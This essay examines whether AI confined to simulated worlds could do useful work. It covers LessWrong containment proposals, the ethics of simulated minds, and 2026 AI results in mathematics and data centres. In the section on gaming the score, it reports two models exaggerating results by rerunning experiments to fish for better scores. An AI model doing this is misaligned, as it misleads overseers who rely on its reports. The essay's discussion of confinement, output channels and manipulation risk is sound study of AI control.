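| Facts latent in recorded data | Where Neptune was in 1846 | The records | The records fit several answers, or the search is too long |
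| Facts that need a new measurement | The exact mass of the Higgs boson before 2012 | Somebody outside to make the measurement | No amount of computing is enough |

A confined AI is best placed to work out the consequences of known laws. Mathematical proofs are similar, with axioms in place of laws, and much of physics and chemistry could in principle be worked out this way too. In practice, the calculations can be too large to carry out. Physicists have had the basic equation for electrons in atoms and molecules since 1926. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, together have 28 electrons. Describing their joint state directly on a coarse grid, with ten points in each of three directions, takes 10³ˣ²⁸ = 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations instead, and they check their accuracy largely by comparing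 them with experiments.

A cleverer AI might find better approximations, but nobody knows how much better. Stephen Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that many systems have no general shortcut, so a human or an AI has to carry out an irreducible amount of computation to find out what they will do.

Facts are latent in recorded data when the measurements already exist but nobody has drawn the conclusion. Suppose three old surveys of the farmer's field are in three different archives, each of a type that is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Someone who has found only one of them will be right 80% of the time. An AI that has read all three and sides with the majority will be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896), without any new measurements.

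Neptune is the classic case of a discovery made from existing data. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the recorded motion of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet must be, and Johann Galle found it within a degree of that position on his first night of searching. Le Verrier later used similar reasoning to predict a planet closer to the Sun than Mercury, but no such planet exists. He was an equally good mathematician both times, and astronomers could tell which prediction was right only by looking through telescopes.

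Extracting latent facts can also take too much computing power. Finzi and colleagues hid some of the starting cells in a rule 30 world and trained models to predict the row four steps later. The computing power the models needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if they had to try every possible combination. Forty hidden cells have more than a trillion combinations. The way records are presented also affects what models learn from them. Models that read chess games with the final position before the moves became better at judging positions than models that read the same games in the usual order.

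Some facts are in nobody's records and don't follow from any known law. For example, the standard theory of particle physics doesn't determine the mass of the Higgs boson. Physicists had narrowed the range using earlier data, but they had to collide protons at CERN and detect what came out to learn that the particle is about 133 times as heavy as a proton. Many everyday facts also have to be observed. A model working with a stored copy of the web can't learn from it whether it rained in Toronto the day after the copy was made.

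It is often hard to tell in advance whether a fact can be worked out from existing records or needs a new measurement. Kelly is sure that biologists don't yet have the data to explain ageing. Yudkowsky's view of evidence suggests that they may have much more of it than they realise. Neither has a way to measure this, and perhaps nobody will know until an AI has searched the literature for an explanation. An uninformed AI, which has no literature to search, can at most work out the consequences of the real laws its designers have put into its world.

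An informed AI can work on the consequences of known laws and on facts that the records imply but don't state. When a question needs a new measurement, the AI can still help by working out which measurement would resolve the most uncertainty. Once people have made the measurement and given it the result, it can discover more than it could from the known laws and existing records alone.

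## How could useful work be got out of a simulated world?

Even with all the laws and records it needs, an AI must have a task, and people must be able to use its work. Between 2015 and 2018, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, proposed several ways to arrange this inside a simulated world. Nobody has built any of them, but commenters identified most of the ways the useful output might be lost.

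### A cure for a simulated patient

Stuart Armstrong, who later co-designed the low-bandwidth and counterfactual Oracles, suggested in *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* (2015) that people could get a real cure from a powerful AI by giving it a patient who exists only in a model. The procedure has five steps:

1. People write an extremely detailed model of a sealed room. It contains a person with advanced cancer, a month's food, air and entertainment, a set of programmable surgical tools and some equipment for mixing chemicals.
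2. They define "alive and not having cancer" as well as they can.
3. The AI sends commands to the equipment, with the goal of making the patient meet the definition. It has no goals that concern anything outside the room.
4. People look at what happened. If they don't like how the AI met the definition, they tighten it, perhaps add some tools, and run everything again.
5. When the patient recovers in a way they approve of, they study the treatment and adapt it for real patients.

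Armstrong expects the AI to kill the patient at first, by exploiting some hole in the definition. If "alive" means only that the heart is beating, for example, the AI could keep the heart going and discard the rest of the patient. This would be a catastrophe in a hospital, but in the model people can just run the simulation again. In *New(ish) AI control ideas*, an index of his proposals, Armstrong says that people who want something from an AI have to define it and then code it. The scheme lets them get the definition wrong several times, which helps because people are much better at seeing what went wrong than at foreseeing it.

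Reruns also let people treat a patient and then see how the same patient would have fared without treatment, which no clinical trial can do. People could give the patient different cancers and ask for a treatment that works on all of them, so that the AI can't rely on a quirk of one case. But Armstrong warns against too many rounds of testing and changing. If people keep adjusting the set-up until they like the result, they are selecting treatments that win their approval, and some of those may not work.

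The output is a complete treatment, of any length, with a record of how the AI arrived at it. This is far more than an Oracle limited to a ten-bit answer can provide. Armstrong thinks people could read it safely because an AI that cares only about the room gains nothing by hiding tricks in its output. As with the counterfactual Oracle, this depends on the AI having the goals its makers intended. One commenter thought that ordinary planning programs are already close to this design. Such a program receives a fixed model of a maze and finds the shortest path through it, and the sealed room would similarly be "a really really big formal math problem".

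Unlike Chalmers, Armstrong would never let the AI out. He thinks the virtual and real worlds are so different that an AI's good behavior in the first doesn't make it safe to let it act in the second. People therefore can't recover the benefits postponed by confinement by releasing the AI later, and anything they gain has to come from copying.

The model would have to be nearly perfect. Armstrong says it would require at least whole-brain emulation, a working software copy of a person's brain. Even a perfect model would test only what people set it up to test. Tumours often return years after treatment, and a room with supplies for a month can't show whether the patient's tumour will. The designers could stock the room for ten years, but then they would have to model ten years of ageing correctly too.

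### Is there any room for invention?

A commenter under Armstrong's post complained that an AI with a fixed model of the world would never surprise anyone. The commenter granted that an AI programmed with a body's blood flow, a tumour and a scalpel would become an amazingly good surgeon, and might find a better way to cut off a tumour's blood supply with an existing instrument. But the commenter wanted inventions, and thought the AI couldn't invent a new instrument.

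Other commenters replied that the AI could design a molecule that kills the cancer, use the tools in the room to build better tools, or draw up plans for tiny machines that travel through the blood. One of them asked whether humans ever "invent a new tool entirely", since everything humans build is made of the same few kinds of particle. The original commenter was not persuaded and asked how an AI could use a tool it had just invented if it wasn't allowed to add the tool to its model.

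A simulated world could produce useful work because a fixed model sets the world's laws but lets the arrangement of things in it change. The rules of chess stay the same, yet players regularly reach positions that nobody has seen before. Likewise, in a world with fixed chemistry, an AI can make a molecule that wasn't there at the start, and the existing laws determine what the molecule does.

How much an AI can invent therefore depends on how detailed the simulation's laws are. If the smallest event in the model is the stroke of a scalpel, the AI can discover only new sequences of strokes, whereas it can invent drugs if the model contains atoms. The commenters disagreed largely because one was thinking of a model of scalpels and blood vessels and the others of a model of physics.

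Nobody can run an atom-by-atom model of something the size of a person, because exact calculations quickly become too large even for table salt. A practical model would have to be detailed in some places and crude in others. Armstrong's follow-up, *Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds* (2016), allows for this. A model of an epidemic could describe cells at one level and people at another, as long as it included laws connecting them, such as how infection changes a person's cells and when the loss of cells kills the person. The AI could then invent things only at the levels the designers had filled in. So the complaint is wrong in principle but partly applies to the models people could actually run.

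The same commenter raised a better objection: anyone who can model a patient this well could give the model and the tools to an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many random variations and keeps the most successful, and get nearly as good a result without a dangerous AI. This is plausible for simple problems. But an evolutionary algorithm has to run the simulation for every variation, and simulating a whole human body for a month would take an enormous amount of computation. A more intelligent system could rule out most bad treatments without simulating them, so intelligence is most valuable where the model is most detailed.

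One reply suggested giving the AI a replicator like the one in *Star Trek*, which makes anything from a blueprint, so that the AI would not have to simulate tedious manufacturing. However, people might end up with a cure that depends on a machine nobody can build.

### Working with a bad model

Armstrong called the general problem of what to do when the model is less than nearly perfect "unsolved". In the 2015 post he suggested asking the AI for a broad category of strategies that contains the best one, since a category might still be useful despite errors that would make a precise recipe fail. He also considered letting a limited program, produced by the AI, work in a real room resembling the modelled one, with people ready to stop it.

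The trouble is that a search for the best treatment in a model is also a search for the model's mistakes. Suppose a model gives each candidate drug a score, which is the drug's true quality plus an error. Suppose also that qualities and errors are independent and both follow the usual bell curve around zero, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e. The expected quality of a drug with score s is

s × σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

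If errors vary as much as true quality does, on average half of a winning score is error. If errors vary twice as much, four fifths is. A cleverer AI will find drugs with higher scores, and on these assumptions those drugs will also be better, but their quality will rise by much less than their scores. If huge errors are more common than in a bell curve, the highest scores may be almost entirely error.

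By March 2016 Armstrong had found a more modest use for faulty models. People could give the AI a library of possible drugs and the details of a site on a protein, ask which drugs would bind there, and test its top thousand suggestions. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of binding in reality, the chance that at least one would bind is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. The chances aren't independent, because all thousand suggestions come from the same model, and if that model has the protein's shape wrong, they may all fail. Armstrong points out that people would then have learned that their model of molecules is very bad.

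Armstrong calls this "testing models to destruction". Every so often the AI will propose something that meets the objective in an absurd way, and people have to decide whether the proposal is brilliant or exploits a flaw in the model. If it exploits a flaw, they patch the model and run the AI again. His example is a plan that sets interest rates to −1%. In many economic models that would have looked like a programming error, but the European Central Bank set one of its main rates below zero in 2014.

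Another example shows how a flaw might get past people who look for it. Armstrong imagines asking an AI with detailed biological and epidemiological models to cure the flu. It designs a virus that rewrites people's DNA and makes them almost immune. People test the virus, see that it works and release it. A few years later it kills everyone. The testers had correctly understood one way the virus would prevent flu, but missed that it would also do so by killing the people who could catch it. Armstrong notes that the designers could have had the model check whether the simulated people were dead, but this kind of check helps only with harms that somebody thinks to check for.

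He concludes that the danger grows as the virtual world becomes richer and more realistic. A world of pure arithmetic can contain neither a lethal virus nor a vaccine. It is therefore hard to improve the scheme just by improving the model, because the detail that makes a cure more likely to work in reality also gives a harmful design more ways to work.

### Halting the simulation for an experiment

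Another commenter under Armstrong's 2015 post suggested a hybrid of simulation and experiment. The computer would simulate the room according to known scientific laws and halt whenever events went too far into conditions where those laws are uncertain. People would then look at what was happening and abandon the run if it was dangerous. Otherwise they would perform a real experiment of that situation, enter the result and let the simulation continue. The commenter thought this would be a good way to build an artificial scientist.

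Suppose the AI has designed a drug that binds to a tumour. The simulation can calculate the binding, but it has no reliable rule for how quickly the liver would break the drug down. The simulation pauses while a laboratory adds the drug to liver cells and measures how much remains after an hour. When this measurement is added to the simulation, the AI may find that the liver breaks down the drug before it reaches the tumour, and change the design.

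The hybrid overcomes the limit on new facts, though slowly. A hundred halts of two weeks each would take nearly four years. But an unconfined AI would also need most of those measurements, so confinement mainly adds the time people take to read each request and decide whether to carry it out. For drug design, that might be a small part of the total time.

It also gives people a say over each step into the real world. Measuring how liver cells break down one compound is a much smaller commitment than building a machine nobody understands. But the AI's behaviour now determines which experiments people consider, so the requests are an output channel. An experiment can also be dangerous even if its purpose is innocent.

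The original commenter objected that the suggestion ignored the agreed condition of a fixed model. Strictly speaking, that's true if the same run continues with new information. People could keep the condition by adding the result and starting again from the beginning, though this would take more computing time. Armstrong had already proposed resetting the AI between runs.

Halting works only if the program can detect its own uncertainty. Programmers who know they have no good theory of the liver can set the simulation to stop there. But the programmers who forgot about air pressure would have set no such stop, and their simulation would still boil water at 100 °C on Everest. The hybrid therefore corrects the gaps that people know about, but the mistakes they are confident in remain until the final test in reality.

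Armstrong's simplest version of the idea would rule out the hybrid. In *Simpler, cruder, virtual world AIs* (2016), people confine the AI until a set time, arrange for it to care only about what happens before then, switch it off, and only then read its output. They mustn't watch it work, because they might be tempted to intervene, so they couldn't supply an experimental result halfway through. Armstrong admits that this design is safe only if its assumptions are perfect. An AI that cared even slightly about later events might add something manipulative to its output if it lost nothing by doing so. He suggests shortening the output or erasing the record of the run. But people would normally want that record, and for a medical treatment it may be the only explanation of why the treatment works.

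### Copying from a toy world

Armstrong had also suggested moving as much of the AI as possible into the modelled room, and perhaps eventually all of it. In July 2018 Alex Mennen developed a similar idea on the same forum. He proposed that people simulate a small world with physics much like ours. An AI runs on an idealised computer inside that world and tries to arrange the rest of it in some desired way. People watch what the AI does and copy its actions.

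Mennen treats the small world as a mathematical object. Once people have specified its laws and starting state, everything that happens in it follows. A bigger computer can show them more of what happens, just as it can print more digits of π, but they can't change it. The AI's goal concerns this object, which doesn't include the people watching, so the AI gains nothing by influencing them. A commenter found this a rather fatalistic picture of an agent with preferences. After Mennen explained it again, the commenter said it made more sense but wasn't sure what beliefs had changed.

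The commenter had more serious doubts about usefulness, finding it hard to imagine a virtual world similar enough to ours for solutions to transfer, even after some adjustment in reality. Mennen agreed that this would limit what people could do with the method but didn't see why it would stop them getting anything useful. He pointed out that much engineering requires no more explicit knowledge of physics than people already have.

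The commenter answered that engineers also rely on much common sense that they can't easily put into words. Their designs meet many unstated requirements, which would be missing from the virtual world by default. If people ask for the lightest bicycle frame that can support an adult, a human designer will leave space for the rider's knees without being told. An AI in a world without knees has no reason to. Its frame would still solve the problem as stated, and the physics would be right.

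To support this, the commenter linked to a collection of anecdotes from researchers who use simulated evolution to breed programs and virtual creatures. In a well-known case of this kind, researchers selected simulated creatures for speed, hoping they would learn to walk. Some grew into tall towers and fell over, because the top of a falling tower moves fast.

Mennen is right that unknown physics isn't the obstacle for much of engineering. The commenter's objection about unstated requirements is strongest for products that people touch, wear or live in. Common sense matters less for a component deep inside a machine, because engineers have already written down the specification it must meet. When an unstated requirement causes trouble, people can often see it at once, as they would with the bicycle, then add it and run the simulation again. The method would be much less useful for a product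 whose users discover what they dislike about it only after years of ownership.

A toy world has to include the AI's own computer, physical laws accurate enough for the task, and every requirement that matters to the people outside. The AI then produces a strategy that works in the toy world. People may still need skill to copy it in the real world, since the AI might build something with idealised equipment that no factory has.

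### A creator who is bad at mathematics

Armstrong and Mennen would give their AI a goal directly. In *What can go wrong with the following protocol for AI containment?* (2016), a forum user called ZoltanBerrigomo instead proposed building a world whose inhabitants solve our problems for reasons of their own. The user asked whether a God who is bad at mathematics might have created the universe so that humans would make discoveries for him.

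Berrigomo imagined a world like the online game *World of Warcraft*, with a neural network about as complex as a human brain controlling each orc and human. There isn't enough natural food, but the sea washes up black pebbles marked with digits and symbols and red pebbles marked with numbers. If an inhabitant lays out a correct factorisation, such as 2 × 3 in black followed by an equals sign and a red 6, the pebbles crack open to reveal enough food to feed a village for a year. An incorrect factorisation does nothing. Longer factorisations give more food, and the numbers on the red pebbles get longer over time.

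Each time the inhabitants reuse a factorisation, they get 1% less food than the time before. The total they can ever get from 2 × 3 = 6 is therefore

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

years of food for one village. After that they need new factorisations, and a civilisation that found a fast general method would be rich. Berrigomo would let the world run for perhaps a few million simulated years and then look through the records. The inhabitants would never receive a request, unlike Sturgeon's Neoterics, and would know nothing about us.

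A simulated world used to solve mathematical problems, such as factorising a number, doesn't need realistic physics, because arithmetic is the same inside and outside the simulation. The answer also doesn't need the kind of real-world testing that a new drug does. The designers need only an exact statement of the problem, a way to build it into the world, and inhabitants intelligent enough to solve it.

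That last requirement takes a lot of computing power. In the comments, Berrigomo assumed that a brain has 10¹¹ neurons, each firing 200 times a second, and that each firing takes ten calculations, which comes to 2 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. A million inhabitants living through a million years in one real year would need 10¹² times as many, or 2 × 10²⁶. Berrigomo's own total was ten times too low. The fastest publicly ranked supercomputer at the end of 2025 was about a hundred million times too slow for this. Another commenter, who started from an estimate for simulating a cat's brain, got a requirement more than a million times higher. Berrigomo added that one superintelligence thinking about factoring for a few thousand simulated years could replace the whole society.

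In a stricter version, a program deletes every record of the world except a solution to one problem chosen in advance, and shows people the solution only if it passes an automatic check. The solution is much safer to read than the full records, but most of what the inhabitants achieved is lost. If they discover a fast way to factor numbers, people outside receive only the factors of a single number and have to run the world again for the next one. A commenter suggested asking for the general method instead, by putting a series of increasingly hard puzzles in the world and ending the simulation when the inhabitants solve the one that people care about. People could test such a method on numbers whose factors they already know, but they would have to run a program written by the inhabitants.

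Commenters pointed out that the strict version works only for problems that a simple program can check, and that the inhabitants would learn nothing interesting about our world. Berrigomo replied that the scheme could in principle work on any question that people can formulate in mathematics, physics, chemistry or biology. But to formulate a question in biology, people would first have to put the relevant facts about living things into the world, and for many diseases they don't know those facts. They also can't build in a question that nobody has thought of, so the pebble world wouldn't give them advice they didn't know they needed. One commenter asked whether a calculator would be better if it answered 6 divided by 3 with "you need to exercise more". Another said that it would, if the advice was valuable.

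### Could the simulated people suffer?

An early commenter on Armstrong's 2015 post said that if the simulated patient is conscious, the sealed room is "a very good torture chamber" with a mad vivisectionist in it. Armstrong replied that he hadn't yet considered this, but that the patient was only an example and he could find safer ones. He thought deliberate torture very unlikely, though a painful death was possible, and said he knew people who might be willing to go through with it if it cured cancer everywhere. The commenter admitted using the word "torture" loosely, but maintained that the patient would probably endure long periods of intense pain unless somebody told the AI to use an anaesthetic.

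Nobody knows whether a brain emulation would be conscious, but the objection is hardest to dismiss for the model Armstrong wanted, because a copy accurate enough to respond to treatment as a person does might well feel pain as a person does. The scheme also needs many runs, and most of the early ones end badly for the patient. With a thousand runs and a 10% chance that emulations are conscious, the expected number of suffering patients would be a hundred. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so someone who only adds up suffering would probably accept this.

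Consent also matters. A volunteer could agree to let doctors copy their brain, and the copy would remember agreeing, but it might change its mind when the surgery began. Armstrong's design makes this worse, because he wanted the patient to be obedient and "dumb" so that the AI couldn't use them for complicated tasks.

In many cases the designers could avoid making simulated patients suffer by leaving out the conscious brain. To test whether a drug shrinks a liver tumour, they need an accurate liver, a blood supply and perhaps an immune system. They would lose information about nausea, confusion and pain, but real patients could report these later in ordinary trials. In the follow-up, Armstrong also advises against putting any human-like minds in the virtual world, but for safety, because the AI might learn to manipulate them.

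Minds are harder to leave out of the pebble world because they do the work, and they are kept hungry to make them do it. Berrigomo expected that they might beg their creators for more pebbles or for immortality, and suggested running the experiment in under a second so that nobody could hear them and give in. Deleting their world afterwards would be what Chalmers called genocide. Berrigomo argued that most of the inhabitants would prefer their lives to never having existed, so their creators would have done them no harm.

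This raises what philosophers call the non-identity problem, the question of whether an act can wrong someone who wouldn't have existed without it. A commenter argued that Berrigomo's test is too easy to pass, because designers could give the orcs such a strong drive to exist that they would choose life even under torture. Berrigomo accepted this and agreed that it sounded repulsive. The commenter is right that a creator who can write people's preferences can't use those preferences to excuse how they are treated. Replacing the hungry villages with a single program that solves the same problems would remove the hunger, but if that program is a superintelligence, nobody knows whether it would be conscious either.

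## What have closed settings delivered in mathematics and computing?

A confined AI should lose the least in mathematics, because a theorem that is true in a simulated world is also true outside it.

People can also have a computer check the proof. Lean, the most widely used program for this, is a programming language in which mathematicians write both a theorem and its proof. The people outside don't have to trust the AI, but they do have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they care about, which is easy to get wrong. For example, when Lean subtracts one natural number from another, it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic (a − b) + b always equals a, but in Lean's natural numbers a = 3 and b = 5 give 5. If a famous conjecture is translated carelessly, an AI might use a difference like this to disprove the Lean version without disproving the conjecture itself.

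### The proofs of 2026

OpenAI has described one case in unusual detail. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about ninety years whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, tends to prevent this. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the speed can still become unlimited in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In the solution, a vortex spirals inward, growing longer and thinner and spinning ever faster, while its total energy stays finite.

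OpenAI used agents, which are copies of a model that can plan and use tools. It told some groups of agents to prove that the motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it doesn't. Nearly 100 agents first solved a similar problem about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from other famous problems, showed them this solution and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. In solving the problem, the agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or word fragments, as much text as a million books.

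The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI monitored and isolated them. This is close to having an informed AI work in its own workspace while people read its proofs. Relying on a stored copy of the web is little handicap in mathematics, because established results such as Jean Leray's 1934 theorem about these equations don't go out of date.

OpenAI's staff took an active part, though most of what they passed to the agents had come from other agents. One useful piece of information did come from outside, a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous questions that includes this one. OpenAI began the project after hearing it. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one.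 OpenAI denies the allegations. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. If such data did help, a model with no recent contact with mathematicians would have been at a disadvantage, even in mathematics.

On 6 October OpenAI published a much larger collection. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model. That is a success rate of 9%, though the model settled only special cases of many of the 372. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. They also note that nobody had yet confirmed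 that the Lean statements matched the original problems. The Lean statement for the most celebrated result, about where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero, is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so there is little room for a mistake.

Most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. OpenAI does not state there whether the model could search the web while it worked.

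Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. The conjecture holds that waves can focus sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment they are far less concentrated than in the worst case. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, dates the proof to 18 October and its Lean version to the following day. The proof covers every number of dimensions. It also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only in 2025.

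OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to organise groups to work out what the new results mean. Lean can verify that a theorem is true, but the experts still have to extract the ideas from the proof. They could not do this under the strict scheme in which a checker reports one bit and discards the proof.

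On 4 December OpenAI released six papers about "exotic" four-dimensional spheres, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but never smoothly, much as a crumpled sheet matches a flat one except at its creases. A single such sphere would disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the proof of one counterexample passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, so the conjecture is false. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, but the Lean check doesn't cover that broader result.

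People have also had less to do to prepare the results. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from earlier in 2026, the system generated the arguments, and staff helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs. By September, a model had written the Lean proof of a Millennium Prize Problem in less than a day.

### Could an uninformed AI do the same?

All these models had learned from human writing, including a great deal of mathematics. In May 2026 one of them disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. The 2026 proofs therefore show that an AI can do outstanding mathematics when people restrict its actions, but they don't show that it could do so if people also kept it ignorant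 of the world.

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess without seeing any human games, is better evidence about what an AI can do without outside knowledge, although it is nearly a decade old. It played against itself, starting with random moves. A neural network estimated which side was winning and which moves looked promising, and a search used these estimates to look ahead and choose a better move. After each game, the program adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the final result more accurately, which improved the next search. It played 44 million games in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Human players then studied its games and copied some of its strategies, such as pushing the pawns at the edge of the board early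 in an attack.

Mathematics has complete rules, as chess does, but a proof checker such as Lean verifies only that a proof is valid, not that the theorem is important. An AI rewarded for every valid proof could keep proving trivial sums like 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 3 = 5 indefinitely. OpenAI's model did not have this problem because it received about 4,000 questions that mathematicians already wanted answered.

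Designers could give an uninformed AI the same questions in Lean, along with Lean's library of established definitions and theorems. The AI would learn a good deal about prime numbers from these but almost nothing about banks or human anatomy. It is unclear how close it would come to the 2026 results, since it would lack the informal explanations from which language models learn how mathematicians think. Still, it is far easier to imagine an uninformed AI doing mathematics than practicing medicine.

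### A rule for real data centres

In computing, Google DeepMind has put into use code that an AI system, AlphaEvolve, developed in a simulator. AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, combines a language model with an evolutionary algorithm. The model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round.

Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the way its data centres assign jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, but they are wasted because no further job will fit. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule that gives each machine a score for a waiting job, and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. Let c be the fraction of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the fraction of its free memory. Then

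score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

Suppose a job would take half the free processor capacity and half the free memory on one machine. Its score there is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On another machine the job would take 90% of the free processor capacity but 10% of the free memory, so its score is about −10.1. The rule picks the first machine, because the last two terms penalise a job that would use up one resource much faster than the other.

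The developers tested the rule in a simulator built from records of real jobs, then introduced it throughout Google's data centres. Google DeepMind reported that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and that measurements in the data centres confirmed the simulator's results.

The rule moved easily from simulation to real use for reasons that don't apply to most inventions. A data centre is a digital system, so a program can record exactly how much memory each job requested. The simulator's score also closely matched Google's goal of wasting less capacity. Before using the rule, engineers could read it in a few seconds and see why it worked.

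AlphaEvolve's language model was trained on plenty of human code, so it is not an example of an uninformed AI. AlphaEvolve also needed an automatic test for every task, which meant people had to know in advance how to measure success.

### When a model can game the score

AI research seems to suit a closed setting equally well, because researchers run most of their experiments on computers. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could do such research by asking each one to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published but that the tested models had never seen. That method lets a language model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Each tested model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips, worth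 thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at best 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much its technique slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, according to Owen and Bye.

Both models also exaggerated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). If a useless technique's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average show a false gain of about 1.5 points, and the best of a hundred about 2.5 points.

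Running an AI experiment many times and reporting only the best run can make a result look better than it is, but the same trick doesn't work on a proof checker such as Lean. No number of attempts will produce a valid proof of a false theorem, and a valid proof is no weaker for the failed attempts before it. AI experiments and Lean both provide feedback without anyone having to ask a customer, but only Lean's feedback can be trusted without further checks. With the experiments, people have to find out how many runs there were and then repeat the best one themselves.

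Epoch AI's further tests suggest that the lack of internet access did not cause the poor results. Newer models, which had probably read the human paper during training, still couldn't match its result. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too, but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when researchers gave it the paper. Finding the paper online would therefore not have been enough, and an unconfined model would probably have done badly as well. The test is better evidence of what these models could do than of what they lost by being confined.

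### Tasks without an automatic check

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does at verifiable tasks and at open-ended ones. A task is open-ended if people can't write a test for a good answer in advance. For example, proving a given theorem is verifiable, but deciding which theorem is worth proving is open-ended.

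There is good evidence for this gap. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents have made progress on research tasks whose success is easy to verify, but that these are only a narrow part of AI research. In its two case studies, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to investigate the main question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the paper judged the work and rejected both results.

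Epoch AI also tried models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the staff's criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers a later round, in which none of the six models tested did the work to the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

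It is harder to say whether the gap is growing, because there is no common scale for comparing progress in topology with progress in graphic design. In mathematics, AI solved its first prominent open problem in May 2026 and hundreds in October. But AI has also improved at open-ended work. When an Epoch AI researcher first tried to automate his own job, the AI failed every task. The later models scored 65%, although on different tasks.

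If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the growing gap would make confinement appear to sacrifice fewer benefits. More of an unconfined AI's benefits would come from proofs and programs, which a confined AI can also produce, so confinement would retain a larger share of the total. The share would rise partly because the unconfined AI was disappointing at everything else. If models become much better at open-ended work, the retained share could fall even though the confined AI was producing as much as before.

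Confinement might also contribute to the gap. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can recognise success, but an AI in the outside world can also learn from an editor who rejects its draft or a customer who returns its product. A permanently confined AI gets such feedback only if people bring it in, or if designers build simulated editors and customers with realistic tastes.

### What are the results worth?

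OpenAI's executives said the Navier–Stokes solution cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that all the text the agents produced, including their work on other problems, would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes part comes to about $6.5 million at those prices. According to Quanta Magazine, the problem carries a $1 million prize, which OpenAI does not intend to claim.

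The October results were far cheaper. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each cost $100 to $1,000. If the model's failures cost as much as its successes, the whole attempt on 4,000 problems cost between $0.4 million and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. That is inexpensive by the standards of academic research, where a single problem can occupy a mathematician for years.

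It's much harder to find anyone who would pay for the answers. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to design aircraft, but no real fluid reaches infinite speed, so the proof gives them no reason to redesign a wing. Leech and colleagues rate the practicality of the result about the zeta function as "none". The result lets some algorithms, such as a test for whether a number is prime, work without random choices, but the versions that use them are already fast.

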